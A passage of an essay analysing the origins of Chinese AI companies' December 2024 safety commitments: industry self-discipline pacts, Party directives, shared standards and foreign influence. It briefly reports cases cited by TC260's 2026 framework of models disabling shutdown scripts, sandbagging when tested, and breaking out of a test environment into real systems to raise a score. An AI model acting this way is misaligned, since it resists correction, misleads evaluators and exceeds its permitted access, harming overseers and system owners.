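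The content rules are no better at explaining the promise to take "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives". TC260-003 covers open source only as something a company uses, requiring a licence for open-source training data and regular checks of open-source software for security flaws. A developer that publishes a model for others to download but runs no chatbot is probably outside its scope. The 2024 document has no requirements for the release itself, though it did affect such developers indirectly by requiring anyone who built a service on another company's model to choose one that had been through filing.

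The Seoul explanation does not easily explain this clause either, since Singer lists it among the differences between the two pledges. He notes that Chinese companies are especially competitive in open-source models. The clause therefore most likely comes from the companies' own business, which neither a content regulator nor the organisers of the Seoul summit had much reason to write about.

The remaining clause includes a promise to study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots. TC260-003 warned about deception and self-replication before Seoul, so the concern has an earlier domestic precedent. But the warning is a weak precedent for the clause itself, because it mentions neither agents nor robots and recommends caution rather than research. The clause also includes a promise to research bias and discrimination, which correspond to nine of the standard's 31 risks. CAICT may have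 started from familiar Chinese concerns and added newer ones from the research literature or from abroad. The July 2025 commitments framework replaced the references to bias, discrimination and uncontrollable elements with a promise to prevent the misuse of AI in high-risk settings.

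## The case that they continue a Chinese tradition of industry self-discipline pacts

The companies made their promises together, in a document that an industry alliance had written for them, though the content rules did not require this. Self-discipline pacts work the same way, and Chinese internet companies have signed them since at least 2002. On this account, CAICT needed no foreign model for a joint pledge, because Chinese associations had been producing them for two decades.

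### The internet pledge of 2002

The Internet Society of China launched its self-discipline pledge on 16 March 2002, and more than 300 companies and organisations had signed by July, according to AP's *China Internet Portals Sign Pact*. Yahoo's China office was one of them. The society wrote the text itself. The Committee to Protect Journalists noted in *New regulations require Internet companies to censor news* (2002) that the society had close ties to the government and 140 members, including news organisations, universities, government offices and private companies.

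In the Internet Society of China's *Public Pledge of Self-Regulation and Professional Ethics for China's Internet Industry* (2002), website operators promised not to publish or link to information that might endanger state security or social stability, and to remove such material when users posted it. Access providers promised to block sites that spread it, including foreign ones. Much of the rest would suit a trade association anywhere, such as promises to compete fairly, keep customers' information confidential and not hack. Any signatory could report another to the society, which could investigate, announce its findings to the other members and expel the offender.

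Companies did not always sign on their own initiative. Tencent (2002) described signing a self-discipline pact on 29 June, with 20 other companies, at an event that Guangdong's communications regulator organised with the provincial internet society. A company could refuse, but it would need a good reason to do so in front of its regulator.

The same summer, two government agencies issued binding rules on internet publishing that banned much the same content as the pledge and added fines, confiscation of equipment and closure. The pledge is very unlikely to have been a trial run for these bans, because the government had already been regulating online content for several years. It did lead to more pledges, including one in December 2003 in which Sina, Sohu, NetEase and dozens of other news sites agreed to "voluntarily submit to government administration and public supervision" (translation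 by the CECC, a US government commission on China).

### Why officials and companies use them

Such an association passes information both ways between companies and the government. Under the 2002 pledge, the Internet Society of China tells members about laws and policies and reports their wishes to the authorities. Members also promise to propose policy and legislation, as do signatories of a later pact on online copyright, translated in DigiChina's *China Internet Network Copyright Self-Discipline Convention*. Officials can therefore find out what companies will accept before writing a rule. Companies can tell officials what they want, and by signing they show that they are cooperating with the people who can shut down their products.

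CAICT argued in its December 2024 risk report, published the same month as the AI pledge, that laws take a long time to write and tend to lag behind technology, while industry norms, guidelines and technical tools can respond quickly and work alongside government regulation. It gave AI agents and embodied intelligence (robots and other AI with a physical body) as examples of fields moving too fast for safety governance. The pledge names the same two fields in its promise on research. CAICT may well have seen the pledge as a way to address them before any regulator did.

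### The AI pledge of 2019

The AIIA published a draft Joint Pledge on Artificial Intelligence Industry Self-Discipline on 31 May 2019 and took comments for a month. The alliance had more than 250 regular members by then, and its 29 council vice-chairs included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and the security company 360, all of which signed the December 2024 commitments. New America, a Washington think tank, noted in its *Translation* (2019) that it was unclear whether every member would sign a final version.

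The draft has eighteen articles, most of them general, and no penalties. Signatories would evaluate the safety and potential risks of AI systems, keep them controllable throughout their lifecycle, and make sure people could promptly take over from a system to avoid the effects of losing control. They would also make decisions explainable, protect privacy, test algorithms for discrimination, encourage open source and keep studying the risks of AI.

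All of this predates the Seoul commitments by five years, so the AIIA did not need them in order to write about loss of control, transparency or research on risk. But the draft does not mention red-teaming, dedicated safety teams, data poisoning or penetration tests of infrastructure, which appear in some of the more specific promises of December 2024.

### Whether the alliance's work became law

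According to Singer, AIIA involvement has tended to come before regulation. He writes that working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and created a joint pledge in 2019 and 2020, and that the recommendations "formed the foundation" for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If he is right, the companies that signed the safety commitments in December 2024 had reason to treat them as an early draft of regulation.

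Matt Sheehan, Singer's colleague at Carnegie, reports in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024) that in early 2019 the CAC asked the AIIA to set up a technical committee on AI and online content. The committee, led by CAICT, drafted a pledge for recommendation algorithms in which companies promised to protect user data, respect users' right to choose and "spread a positive and healthy online culture". It also wrote technical requirements for news and finance services, and by 2020 the AIIA was certifying news recommendation systems.

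Sheehan calls this work a "rough sketch" of the rules to come. The regulation that the CAC completed in December 2021 gives users the right to turn off recommendations and requires companies to "actively transmit positive energy".

But the main concern behind the regulation was older than the committee. In September 2017 the website of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, attacked recommendation algorithms in three articles on consecutive days, with ByteDance's news app Toutiao as the chief target. The last article called on companies to discipline themselves and on the government to improve its regulations. The following April the CAC had app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. In December 2019, with the committee still at work, the CAC issued content rules that already required recommendation systems to promote "positive" material and respect users' choices.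 Other parts of the 2021 regulation have nothing to do with the pledge. Its protections for delivery workers, for example, followed a public outcry in 2020 over a magazine exposé.

Singer's claim is weaker for deepfakes. The committee collected examples and built a prototype system for handling fabricated videos, but Sheehan describes no pledge on the subject. The CAC was already requiring labels on some deepfakes in November 2019. The regulation's central term, "deep synthesis", came from Tencent's policy institute, which wanted a less threatening name than "deepfake".

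So the AIIA's work contributed to the rules, but "foundation" is too strong. It is also unclear which pledge Singer means. The general draft of May 2019 doesn't mention recommendation algorithms or deepfakes, and the committee's separate pledge is the one that resembles the later regulation.

The precedent is still relevant to the December 2024 commitments, partly because some of the same people were involved in the alliance's safety work. Shi Lin, the CAICT director who headed the 2019 committee, also heads the safety governance committee that the AIIA founded in September 2023. A potentially important difference is that the 2019 request came from the CAC, which could turn the results into law. No such request is known to have prompted the December 2024 commitments.

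### Two pacts on AI agents

In July 2026 the Internet Society of China, which was behind the 2002 pledge, released a pact on how AI agents handle personal information. The 31 first signatories included Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance's Volcano Engine, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). CAICT's chief engineer explained the pact at the launch. In line with the idea of a pact as a trial run, this one was meant to fill a gap where agents had no specific rules, as 凤凰网科技's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 连尚集团等31家企业为首批签署方* (2026) reported.

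A broader pact on agents in November, by contrast, followed a state instruction. The CAC, the state planning commission and MIIT had issued opinions on agents on 8 May, as 马 reported in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (2026). One task they set was to strengthen industry self-discipline. A national federation of internet associations then organised the drafting, and CAICT wrote the pact with Tencent, Alibaba, Huawei and others, 20 organisations in all. 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026) describes the pact as a way of carrying out that task.

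Several of the pact's promises concern safety. CAICT and the companies promise to assess risks in advance, monitor agents while they run and cut them off when they behave abnormally. These measures are meant to prevent leaks of private data, actions beyond an agent's authority and loss of control. The pact is a month old, so it is too early to say whether any of these promises will become binding.

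### What the December 2024 text has in common with them

The China AI Industry Alliance (AIIA) version of the commitments opens much as a self-discipline pact does. In the preamble, the companies promise "through industry self-regulation" to support high-quality development with high-level safety measures, and describe themselves as "subject to the oversight of all stakeholders".

The promise about oversight is better evidence of a Chinese origin than the appeal to self-regulation, which Singer also finds in the Seoul commitments. Signatories of the 2002 pledge accepted supervision and criticism from the public. News sites did the same in the Internet Society of China's *Pledge of Self-Discipline for Internet News Information Services* (2003), and similar promises appear in the copyright pact, the AIIA's 2019 draft and the announcement of the November 2026 pact. In Seoul, by contrast, companies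 promised to explain what part outsiders play in checking their work, which is more specific and doesn't place them under anyone's supervision.

The list of signatories also looks like the membership of an industry association:

| Main business | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Large internet and technology companies | Alibaba, Ant, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Volcano Engine |
| Language-model start-ups | 01.AI, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu |
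| Telecommunications | China Mobile, China Telecom's AI subsidiary |
| Computer vision | Megvii, SenseTime |
| Speech recognition and business AI | iFlytek, Fourth Paradigm |
| Cybersecurity | 360 |

(Readers who check the English list will find DeepSeek there as "DeepQuest" and MiniMax as "Xiyu".)

CAICT would not have needed the two state-owned telecoms groups or 360 if it had wanted only the developers of China's most advanced models. Their presence makes more sense if the AIIA was recruiting from across its industry, and the promises on infrastructure and data apply to them as much as to DeepSeek. The November 2026 pact has a similar mixture, with phone makers and several security companies beside the internet giants, and at least eight of the seventeen AIIA signatories, or their affiliates, helped to draft it. But a mixed list is only modest support for this account, because some of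 these companies fit more than one category (SenseTime and China Telecom also train large models) and the Seoul signatories included Samsung and IBM.

In other respects the December 2024 text is only loosely a pact. It isn't called one and, unlike the 2002 pact, has no numbered articles on membership, complaints or expulsion. The tradition also doesn't explain why the companies set no red lines. In December 2025 eight platforms, including JD.com and Meituan, signed an AI pledge with Beijing's consumer association that set "compliance red lines", according to MLex's *Chinese platforms sign first responsible-AI pledge after probe flags oversight gaps* (2025). These prohibit particular conduct rather than set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but they show that a Chinese pledge can contain firm limits.

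### Governments that arrange promises elsewhere

State involvement does not make the form distinctively Chinese either. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* announced that Britain and South Korea had "secured commitment" from the sixteen companies in Seoul. The White House had obtained voluntary promises from American developers the year before. In all these cases, officials asked companies to promise publicly to do something that no law required.

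China differs in having a standing organisation between the government and the companies. The British and South Korean governments announced companies' commitments themselves, at a summit. In China, MIIT's think tank, CAICT, runs an industry alliance, the AIIA, which can bring its members back for the next pledge. Sheehan notes that CAICT and the AIIA also evaluate and certify AI products, from software frameworks to turnstiles with facial recognition. A certificate doesn't give a company full legal protection, but it helps the company sell to government buyers and suggests where regulation is going. A company that refuses to sign a pledge will probably still need the same organisations for its next certificate. Leading American developers have their own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but it is not an arm of a government ministry.

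The tradition therefore explains fairly well why the AIIA issued the commitments, why so many kinds of company signed them and why they promised to accept oversight. It explains the contents much less well. Chinese associations have used pacts for news, copyright, personal data and AI agents, so drafters who chose this form would still have had to find the measures elsewhere.

The date of the December 2024 commitments is just as hard to explain by the tradition of self-discipline pacts. The AIIA could have issued a new pledge in any year after 2019, and large language models had been an obvious subject since early 2023. The November 2026 pact has a documented reason for its timing, since CAICT and its partners were carrying out a task set in a government document six months earlier. The preamble to the December 2024 commitments cites no such document.

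## The case that Party and state directives produced them

A Party document might explain the timing of the pledge. In July 2024, five months before the companies signed it, the Communist Party's Third Plenum called on the country to "establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system" (建立人工智能安全监管制度), in the translation that Singer and Sheehan use. A third plenum sets China's economic and social direction about once every five years, so ministries and the companies they oversee read its decisions closely. On this account, the pledge was one of the responses to the plenum's call.

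### The directives

A similar instruction preceded the plenum's sentence. In October 2023 the Global AI Governance Initiative asked developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It also called for "tiered and category-based management", meaning stricter treatment for riskier systems. Xi presented the Initiative to foreign governments, but Chinese agencies cite it at home as a policy to carry out.

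Party and state directives continued after the pledge. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI, where Xi warned of unprecedented risks and challenges (前所未遇风险挑战) and called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. That August the State Council, China's cabinet, issued opinions on "AI Plus", a campaign to spread AI through the economy.

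By 2026 the leadership was addressing loss of control directly. Xi said at the World AI Conference in July that AI should "always remain under human control", according to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In August Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation.

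Only the Initiative and the plenum decision came early enough to have prompted the December 2024 commitments. The later directives could at most have prompted the July 2025 revision and the pacts on AI agents.

### How a phrase becomes work

A Party decision often names a goal without saying who should pursue it, and agencies compete for the job. Singer and Sheehan explain that the order in which agencies sign a major regulation affects their budgets and their officials' careers. A ministry therefore has a reason to produce something in response to a new Party phrase before its rivals do.

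Before the State Council issued its opinions, AI Plus was what they call a "policy meme". It assigned no tasks to particular ministries, but it showed what the leadership wanted and made it easier for others to find money and staff. The north-eastern province of Liaoning responded by setting a target of 100 billion yuan for its AI industry by 2027.

AI safety has a more regular route through TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, where companies help write the guidance they later follow. *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (新华网, 2026) reports that the committee prepared the third edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework under the guidance of the CAC, the internet regulator. It brought in the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the CAC's own technical centres, research institutes and companies. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) reported that "leading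 enterprises" had also helped with the second edition.

Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance said in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that industry associations can extend this work by collecting case studies, passing on incident reports and writing group standards. Some group standards may later become industry or national standards.

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, does similar work for its own ministry. It opens the foreword to its January 2026 blue book with the AI Plus opinions and says it will distil the year's "macro requirements" (宏观要求) on AI governance for industry. CAICT would not have needed an order to do this, because an institute that works for a ministry can tell which directive to start from. The same may have been true when it drafted the pledge.

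### Three editions of TC260's framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework adds detail to the leadership's short phrases about AI safety. TC260 has published a new edition every September since 2024. The framework isn't law, but in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, calls it a benchmark that regulators may use in overseeing companies.

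| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk classes | Risks inherent in the technology and risks in its use | Adds derivative risks, such as those to employment and ethics | Keeps all three and gives agents and robots their own headings |
| Risk grading | Calls for tiers but gives no detailed criteria | Introduces grading principles | Grades by setting, level of intelligence and scale of use |
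| Loss of control | A future possibility, listed last among "ethical risks" | The subject of a new governing principle | Also a present problem, with examples of model behaviour |

The treatment of loss of control changed most. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) warns that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. It lists this risk after discrimination and changes to the social order. Its technical measures against ethical risks are filtering out discrimination and having emergency controls in key sectors, which would do little to stop a model from copying itself.

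In the second edition, TC260 added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control" and the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. A new appendix on trustworthy AI puts human control first, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). China Daily (2025) reported that Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory called the change a "major leap" in a commentary on the CAC's website.

Carnegie also points to the second edition's discussion of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, including a measure to keep sensitive data on them out of training sets. But the first edition already included that measure.

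By the third edition of its framework, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 was citing industry reports of models that altered or disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, and of others that deliberately performed worse when they noticed they were being tested. In another reported case, a model broke out of its test environment and into real systems to improve its score.

For agents, TC260 lists four kinds of risk:

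- misuse of identities and permissions
- errors or hijacking in reasoning and planning
- hijacked or poisoned tools
- distorted, poisoned or stolen memories

An appendix then sets out how to manage them.

In the preface, TC260 says that models already show a "self-accelerating" tendency as they optimise and recursively improve themselves. It calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what humans can foresee and control.

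This edition repeats some of the leadership's wording. The principle on loss of control includes the Politburo session's "technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response" (技术监测、风险预警、应急响应) and ends with AI always under human control. But the leadership also adopts wording from TC260. When Xi spoke in July 2026 of "intrinsic and derivative risks", he was using categories that TC260 had introduced in its first two editions, so a shared phrase doesn't prove that the leadership came up with it.

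### What reached the company pledges

In the first edition, TC260 comes close to requesting a pledge. It recommends guiding and supporting AI and cybersecurity associations to write "self-regulation conventions that exceed regulatory requirements and serve exemplary roles". Three months later, the AIIA, an AI association, issued the December 2024 commitments.

The sentence is the best single piece of evidence for this account, but it falls well short of an order to write the commitments. It names no association and sets no deadline. TC260 also works under the CAC, whereas the AIIA and CAICT answer to the industry ministry. Chinese associations had already been writing such conventions for two decades without this encouragement.

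The pledge and the framework also share some content. TC260 asks service providers to publicise their products' capabilities, limits and intended uses, and to explain the limits in contracts or service agreements. The pledge's promise on disclosure is almost the same. The framework also covers data poisoning and encryption, which are in the pledge but not in the filing tests for chatbots, so it is a better domestic source for those clauses than the content rules are. The pledge's promise to study "uncontrollable elements" resembles the framework's heading on AI "becoming uncontrollable in the future".

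Other parts of the pledge have no such source. The first edition does not mention red-teaming or dedicated safety teams, and its warning about loss of control does not refer to agents or robots. The companies also left out much of what TC260 included, such as ideological security, "cognitive warfare" and a proposal to register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass a threshold. Registration would have come closest to the supervision that the plenum had called for, but only a regulator could set it up.

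Later pledges moved closer to TC260's framework, which had warned in 2024 that AI could help people misuse dangerous technologies. The July 2025 revision of the commitments added a promise to prevent misuse in high-risk settings. The revision also came three months after the Politburo session, which would fit this account, although by then CnAISDA, the new body for talking to foreign safety institutes, had taken over the text.

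### Five months after the plenum

The plenum came first, then the framework, then the pledge, which is consistent with a chain of command. The ministry could have told CAICT to respond to the plenum. But the companies could also have expected regulation and made promises in the hope of shaping it, or CAICT might have written the pledge in response to the Seoul commitments and released it in December regardless of what the Party had said.

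The evidence for a link to directives is stronger for the November 2026 pact on AI agents than for the December 2024 commitments. The pact was written to carry out the opinions, which, according to AsiaOne, call for developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Its promises to monitor agents and cut them off largely overlap with those measures. The December 2024 commitments match directives only partly. Their preamble uses Party language about high-quality development and high-level safety, but this language is too common in Chinese industry documents to be traced to a particular directive.

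The companies that signed were more likely anticipating what the authorities wanted than following a direct order. Singer and Sheehan write that many Chinese AI companies had fairly wide latitude over their frontier safety policies before DeepSeek's success in early 2025 brought them closer attention from the Party. Logogram's newsletter post *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* says more broadly that the state constrains and prods Chinese companies without fully controlling them. A company with that much freedom could still have thought it prudent to sign after the plenum put AI safety on the agenda.

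Events after the plenum fit the directive account poorly. Some observers took the plenum decision to mean that the government would set up formal work on frontier safety, but Singer and Sheehan report that months passed without clear signs of a government-connected institution. CnAISDA then appeared in February 2025, on the sidelines of the Paris summit, as a platform for engagement with no supervisory powers. If the plenum had been the main cause of the commitments, we would expect some sign of the supervisory system before a voluntary pledge and a body for meeting foreigners.

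Part of this objection rests on a misreading. The plenum called for a *zhidu* (制度), which can mean either a set of rules or an agency, and set a 2029 deadline for its reforms. By that measure, TC260's framework and the 2026 opinions on agents count as progress. But a deadline five years away put little pressure on anyone to produce a pledge by December 2024.

### Foreign ideas in the directives

Even if the directives prompted the pledge, its ideas could still be foreign. The first edition of TC260's framework contains a sentence that almost certainly came from the United States.

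In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that defined a class of powerful models by the serious risks they could pose to security, the economy and public health. Its first example of such a risk was making it much easier "for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire, or use" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its second was automated discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities against "a wide range of potential targets".

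Eleven months later, TC260 warned of serious risks to national security, economic security and public health. Its first example was AI that greatly reduces what non-experts need to "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" such weapons. Its second was AI that enables cyberattacks on "a wide range of potential targets" by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The three areas of risk, the four verbs and the two examples appear in the same order as in the earlier text, which two groups of drafters are very unlikely to have produced independently. TC260 did drop radiological weapons and add missiles.

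The framework opens by stating that it implements the Global AI Governance Initiative, and it does not mention the American order. So a Chinese state document can implement a Chinese directive and still contain text taken from a foreign source. A company that based its commitments on the framework might have adopted foreign text indirectly without knowing it.

Singer and Sheehan write that after late 2022, senior academics and experts with close government ties began to discuss catastrophic risks, and that international conversations increasingly shaped Chinese governance. MLex's *China updates AI safety framework to refine risk controls* (2025) likewise describes the framework's second edition as an effort to align with global trends.

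*How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) argues against convergence, and the framework also gives that argument some support. The borrowed sentence appears alongside risks that few Western safety documents would list, including threats to ideological security and "certain countries" disrupting China's chip supply. Foreign ideas entered the directives, but the Party's older concerns remained. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024), published a month after the plenum, likewise found that AI safety was rising on Beijing's list of priorities but was still linked to geopolitical competition and technological progress.

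Foreign experience probably influenced the third edition too. One of its examples, a model that broke into outside systems to improve a test score, closely resembles the July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model breached Hugging Face. But Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, which signed the December 2024 commitments, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that American developers were debating. He suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up before they could "also feel the risks" (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*).

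## The case that Chinese and Western authors reached the same measures independently

Even if Chinese models were less advanced than American ones in 2024, their developers already had many of the same problems. An engineer who had never read a safety pledge but had to make a large language model safe would test it before release and after each update, because she couldn't predict its behaviour from its code. She would protect its training data and servers, because attackers could reach the model through either. She would plan how to respond to the failures she missed, and she would describe the model's weaknesses to users, who couldn't see them for themselves. She would also need a team in charge of this work. These measures are a good part of what the seventeen companies promised in the December 2024 commitments.

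If any competent drafter would arrive at these measures, finding them in two pledges is weak evidence of borrowing. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of drafters who worked from the Seoul commitments would include a promise to test models, as would 90% of drafters who had never seen them. Finding the promise then multiplies the odds of borrowing by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Five such promises multiply the odds by about 1.3, which raises the probability of borrowing from 50% to 57%. An odd phrase is much stronger evidence. If 30% of borrowers would keep it and only 1% of independent drafters would think of it, finding it multiplies the odds by 30 and raises the probability from 50% to 97%.

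### What CAICT had written before Seoul

CAICT had been writing about these measures for years. In December 2020, its security institute published *人工智能安全框架（2020 年）* (魏, 魏 and colleagues, 2020), a framework for protecting AI systems. Baidu, Tencent, 360, the start-up RealAI and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences were co-drafters. The framework states that nobody in the world had yet proposed one like it and that existing cybersecurity frameworks did not suit AI. Baidu, Tencent and 360 signed the pledge four years later.

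The framework already covers much of what the companies later promised:

| Subject of the promise in December 2024 | CAICT's framework of 2020 |
|---|---|
| Safety teams | A responsible department, specialists in other departments and a separate body to check their work |
| Model testing | Tests of robustness and fairness, some of which simulate attacks |
| Data | Removal of poisoned data, encryption and tracing of sources |
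| Infrastructure | Code audits, automated searches for software flaws and isolated environments |
| Transparency | Explanations of a system's decisions, but no public statement of what it can and cannot do |
| Research | A call for academics and companies to develop the defences still missing |

This is a domestic precedent for the promise of dedicated safety teams, which neither the AIIA's 2019 draft nor TC260's framework provides. CAICT also discussed data poisoning in detail. It suggested, for example, hiding a label in each piece of data to record who supplied it, along with a digital fingerprint to show whether anyone has altered it.

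The framework addresses the AI of its time, though, and its worked examples are self-driving cars, credit-risk models and deepfakes. 魏 and colleagues concentrate on faults in AI systems and attacks on them, and leave misuse mainly to laws and regulators. They do not mention red-teaming or dangerous capabilities.

They do recommend a kind of threshold, called a "circuit breaker" (安全熔断). When an application's confidence in its own answer falls too low, it hands the decision to a person or follows a fixed rule. One of their examples is a self-driving car that pulls over when it meets a situation it can't handle. The rule has the same if-then form as a Western frontier safety framework, but it governs a single decision by a machine, not whether a company should keep developing a model.

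A second document, the *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), is broader. CAICT wrote it with JD Explore Academy, a research lab at the e-commerce company JD. It called for AI to be controllable, reliable, transparent, explainable and inclusive, with privacy protection and clear responsibilities. Three years before the Seoul summit, it also recommended more legislation, commercial insurance for AI and caution in research on artificial general intelligence. But it named stability, explainability and fairness as the core issues, not dangerous capabilities.

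By then CAICT was also testing products. It launched its first official "Trustworthy AI Evaluation" in April 2021 and invited companies to submit their systems, as Sheehan reported in MacroPolo's *Beijing’s Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn’t So Dissimilar from the World’s* (2021). He expected the tests to be crude at first but to improve.

CAICT continued this work in its *Artificial Intelligence White Paper (2022)*, which covers governance initiatives on trustworthiness and safety. Its 2026 blue book cites a 2022 edition of the security framework as one of the book's foundations. CAICT's December 2024 risk report describes its advice to industry as a continuation of the 2021 white paper.

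CAICT therefore had a domestic source for much of the pledge's content. But in all these documents it was advising companies, and no company promised anything. The documents explain what CAICT might put in a pledge much better than why it decided to write one.

### Shared professional sources

CAICT's earlier work also drew partly on an American source. In the 2020 framework, 魏 and colleagues rank a company's defences in five levels: architecture, passive defence, active defence, threat intelligence and counterattack. In a footnote, they credit a 2015 scale by Robert M. Lee of SANS, an American cybersecurity training organisation. CAICT kept Lee's levels and their order but replaced his measures for ordinary computer systems with measures for AI.

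Western AI developers also employ people trained in cybersecurity. Penetration tests, access controls and incident response plans were routine in that field long before developers applied them to language models. Chinese and Western drafters who each consulted their own security staff could easily produce similar lists of measures.

Risk management has two more recent common sources. The AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in January 2023, is a voluntary guide with four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should run an AI management system, and companies can hire auditors to certify that they comply. Both came out before the Seoul summit, and CAICT's December 2024 risk report discusses both.

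CAICT's own advice in that report also has four parts: build a governance system, identify risks, assess them and respond. These closely match NIST's four functions, in the same order. But CAICT divides assessment into analysis of how likely and serious a risk is, and evaluation of whether it is acceptable. That division is in ISO 31000, an older standard for managing risk in any organisation, which NIST also cites. CAICT could have used either document or both, though its separate heading for governance looks more like NIST's framework.

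This is a case of a shared source, which differs from both borrowing and independence. If CAICT borrowed from the Seoul text, its pledge would have been different without the Seoul summit. If both groups relied on an older standard, CAICT could have written the same clause without the summit. The clause is independent only if the Chinese drafters would have written it even if no foreign author had ever published on the subject.

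Shared sources also make it harder to call a clause Western or Chinese. Lee's scale and the NIST framework are American, but ISO standards are international, and Chinese experts sit on the committee that writes ISO's AI standards. A clause based on ISO/IEC 42001 could be partly Chinese even if a British company adopted it first. If Chinese and Western drafters both learned the term "incident response" from cybersecurity, they probably mean much the same thing by it, although neither copied the other.

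### Telling the explanations apart

Editors of ancient texts have a similar problem when they try to work out which manuscripts were copied from which. Shared correct readings don't help much, because any two careful scribes will preserve them. The editors look instead for shared mistakes, which two scribes are unlikely to make independently.

In a safety pledge, the equivalent of a mistake is any detail that the problem itself does not dictate. CAICT's five levels would point to Lee's scale even without the footnote. An AI company has obvious reasons to defend its systems, but hardly any reason to make counterattack the highest level of safety. (魏 and colleagues reduce it to tracing those responsible for an incident and taking legal action against attackers.)

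In CAICT's December 2024 report, a red team attacks and a blue team defends, as in American usage. In Chinese military exercises, the opposing force is normally blue. This suggests that the report's colours came from abroad, but not from the Seoul commitments in particular, since people in cybersecurity had used them for years.

Gaps that two pledges share can also be evidence of a common source. In 2020 CAICT adopted ISO's life cycle for AI systems, which has eight stages from the first idea to retirement. If two pledges followed these stages and both skipped the same one in the middle, coincidence would be a poor explanation. But if both left out a burdensome commitment, such as a duty to stop development, that would show very little, because most companies would prefer not to make it.

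Two texts that share an odd detail were probably not written independently, but both may have taken it from an earlier source. A detail is evidence that CAICT borrowed from the Seoul commitments only if it appears in them and not in older sources. The idea of managing risk across an AI system's "life cycle" doesn't qualify, because CAICT had already taken it from ISO in 2020, before the Seoul signatories committed to it.

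Shared source standards also can't fully explain the similarities between pledges. In its 2026 blue book, CAICT observes that ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework both call on organisations to identify, assess and respond to risks, and that developers struggle to put such abstract requirements into practice. Standards this general can explain why two pledges both promise to manage risk, but not why both include the same specific measure, let alone describe it in the same unusual words.

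### What Chinese experts had read

CAICT's researchers had been reading Western work all along, which rules out strict independence. Their 2021 white paper surveys dozens of foreign initiatives, including the G20's AI principles, European regulation and projects at IBM. Sheehan found that the paper's five characteristics of trustworthy AI map "almost exactly" onto a framework that the consulting firm Deloitte had published the year before, and he took this as a sign of outside influence on Chinese thinking.

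Shared ideas alone would be weak evidence of borrowing. *Trust Issues*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares several countries' policies with the research literature and reports a consensus on accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. These cover most of CAICT's list. The close match with one framework is harder to attribute to chance, because these ideas could be grouped under a few headings in many ways.

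CAICT itself traced most technical areas of AI security research to the United States. In 2020, 魏 and colleagues listed eight active areas and the country that had first proposed each one. They credited the United States with seven and China with one, the search for flaws in open-source machine-learning software, which they attributed specifically to 360, one of their co-drafters. An earlier Chinese white paper on AI security, which New America translated in February 2019, mentioned Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

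A company can learn about a measure from foreign research and adopt it for domestic reasons. A Chinese engineer, for example, might read about data poisoning in an American paper and then guard against it because someone has tampered with her own data. For the older measures in the pledge, this mixture is more plausible than either strict independence or direct copying from Seoul.

Independent development is less plausible for the newer concepts, and the Chinese vocabulary can hide how new they are. In 2020 CAICT already used the word *shikong* (失控), or loss of control, but it meant applications that malfunction or come under attack, such as a self-driving car or an intelligent system in a chemical plant, not a model that resists shutdown. By December 2024 CAICT was citing OpenAI's admission that its o1 model had increased the risk of misuse, including for chemical and biological weapons.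 In October 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer) still described loss of control and the abuse of open-source models as growing concerns in a Chinese standards roadmap.

Thresholds for dangerous capabilities would be the hardest measure to explain as independently developed. Western developers began publishing them only in late 2023, so CAICT had no older professional standard to take them from, and a Chinese pledge that included them would almost certainly have borrowed them. The December 2024 commitments omit them, and most of the measures in those commitments are old enough to have come from other sources.

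## The case that they are addressed to foreign audiences

Shared professional sources can explain how CAICT knew about penetration tests and data poisoning, but not why it released a pledge by Chinese companies in English. According to the signalling account, CAICT, its ministry or the companies published the promises mainly to change what foreigners believed about Chinese AI.

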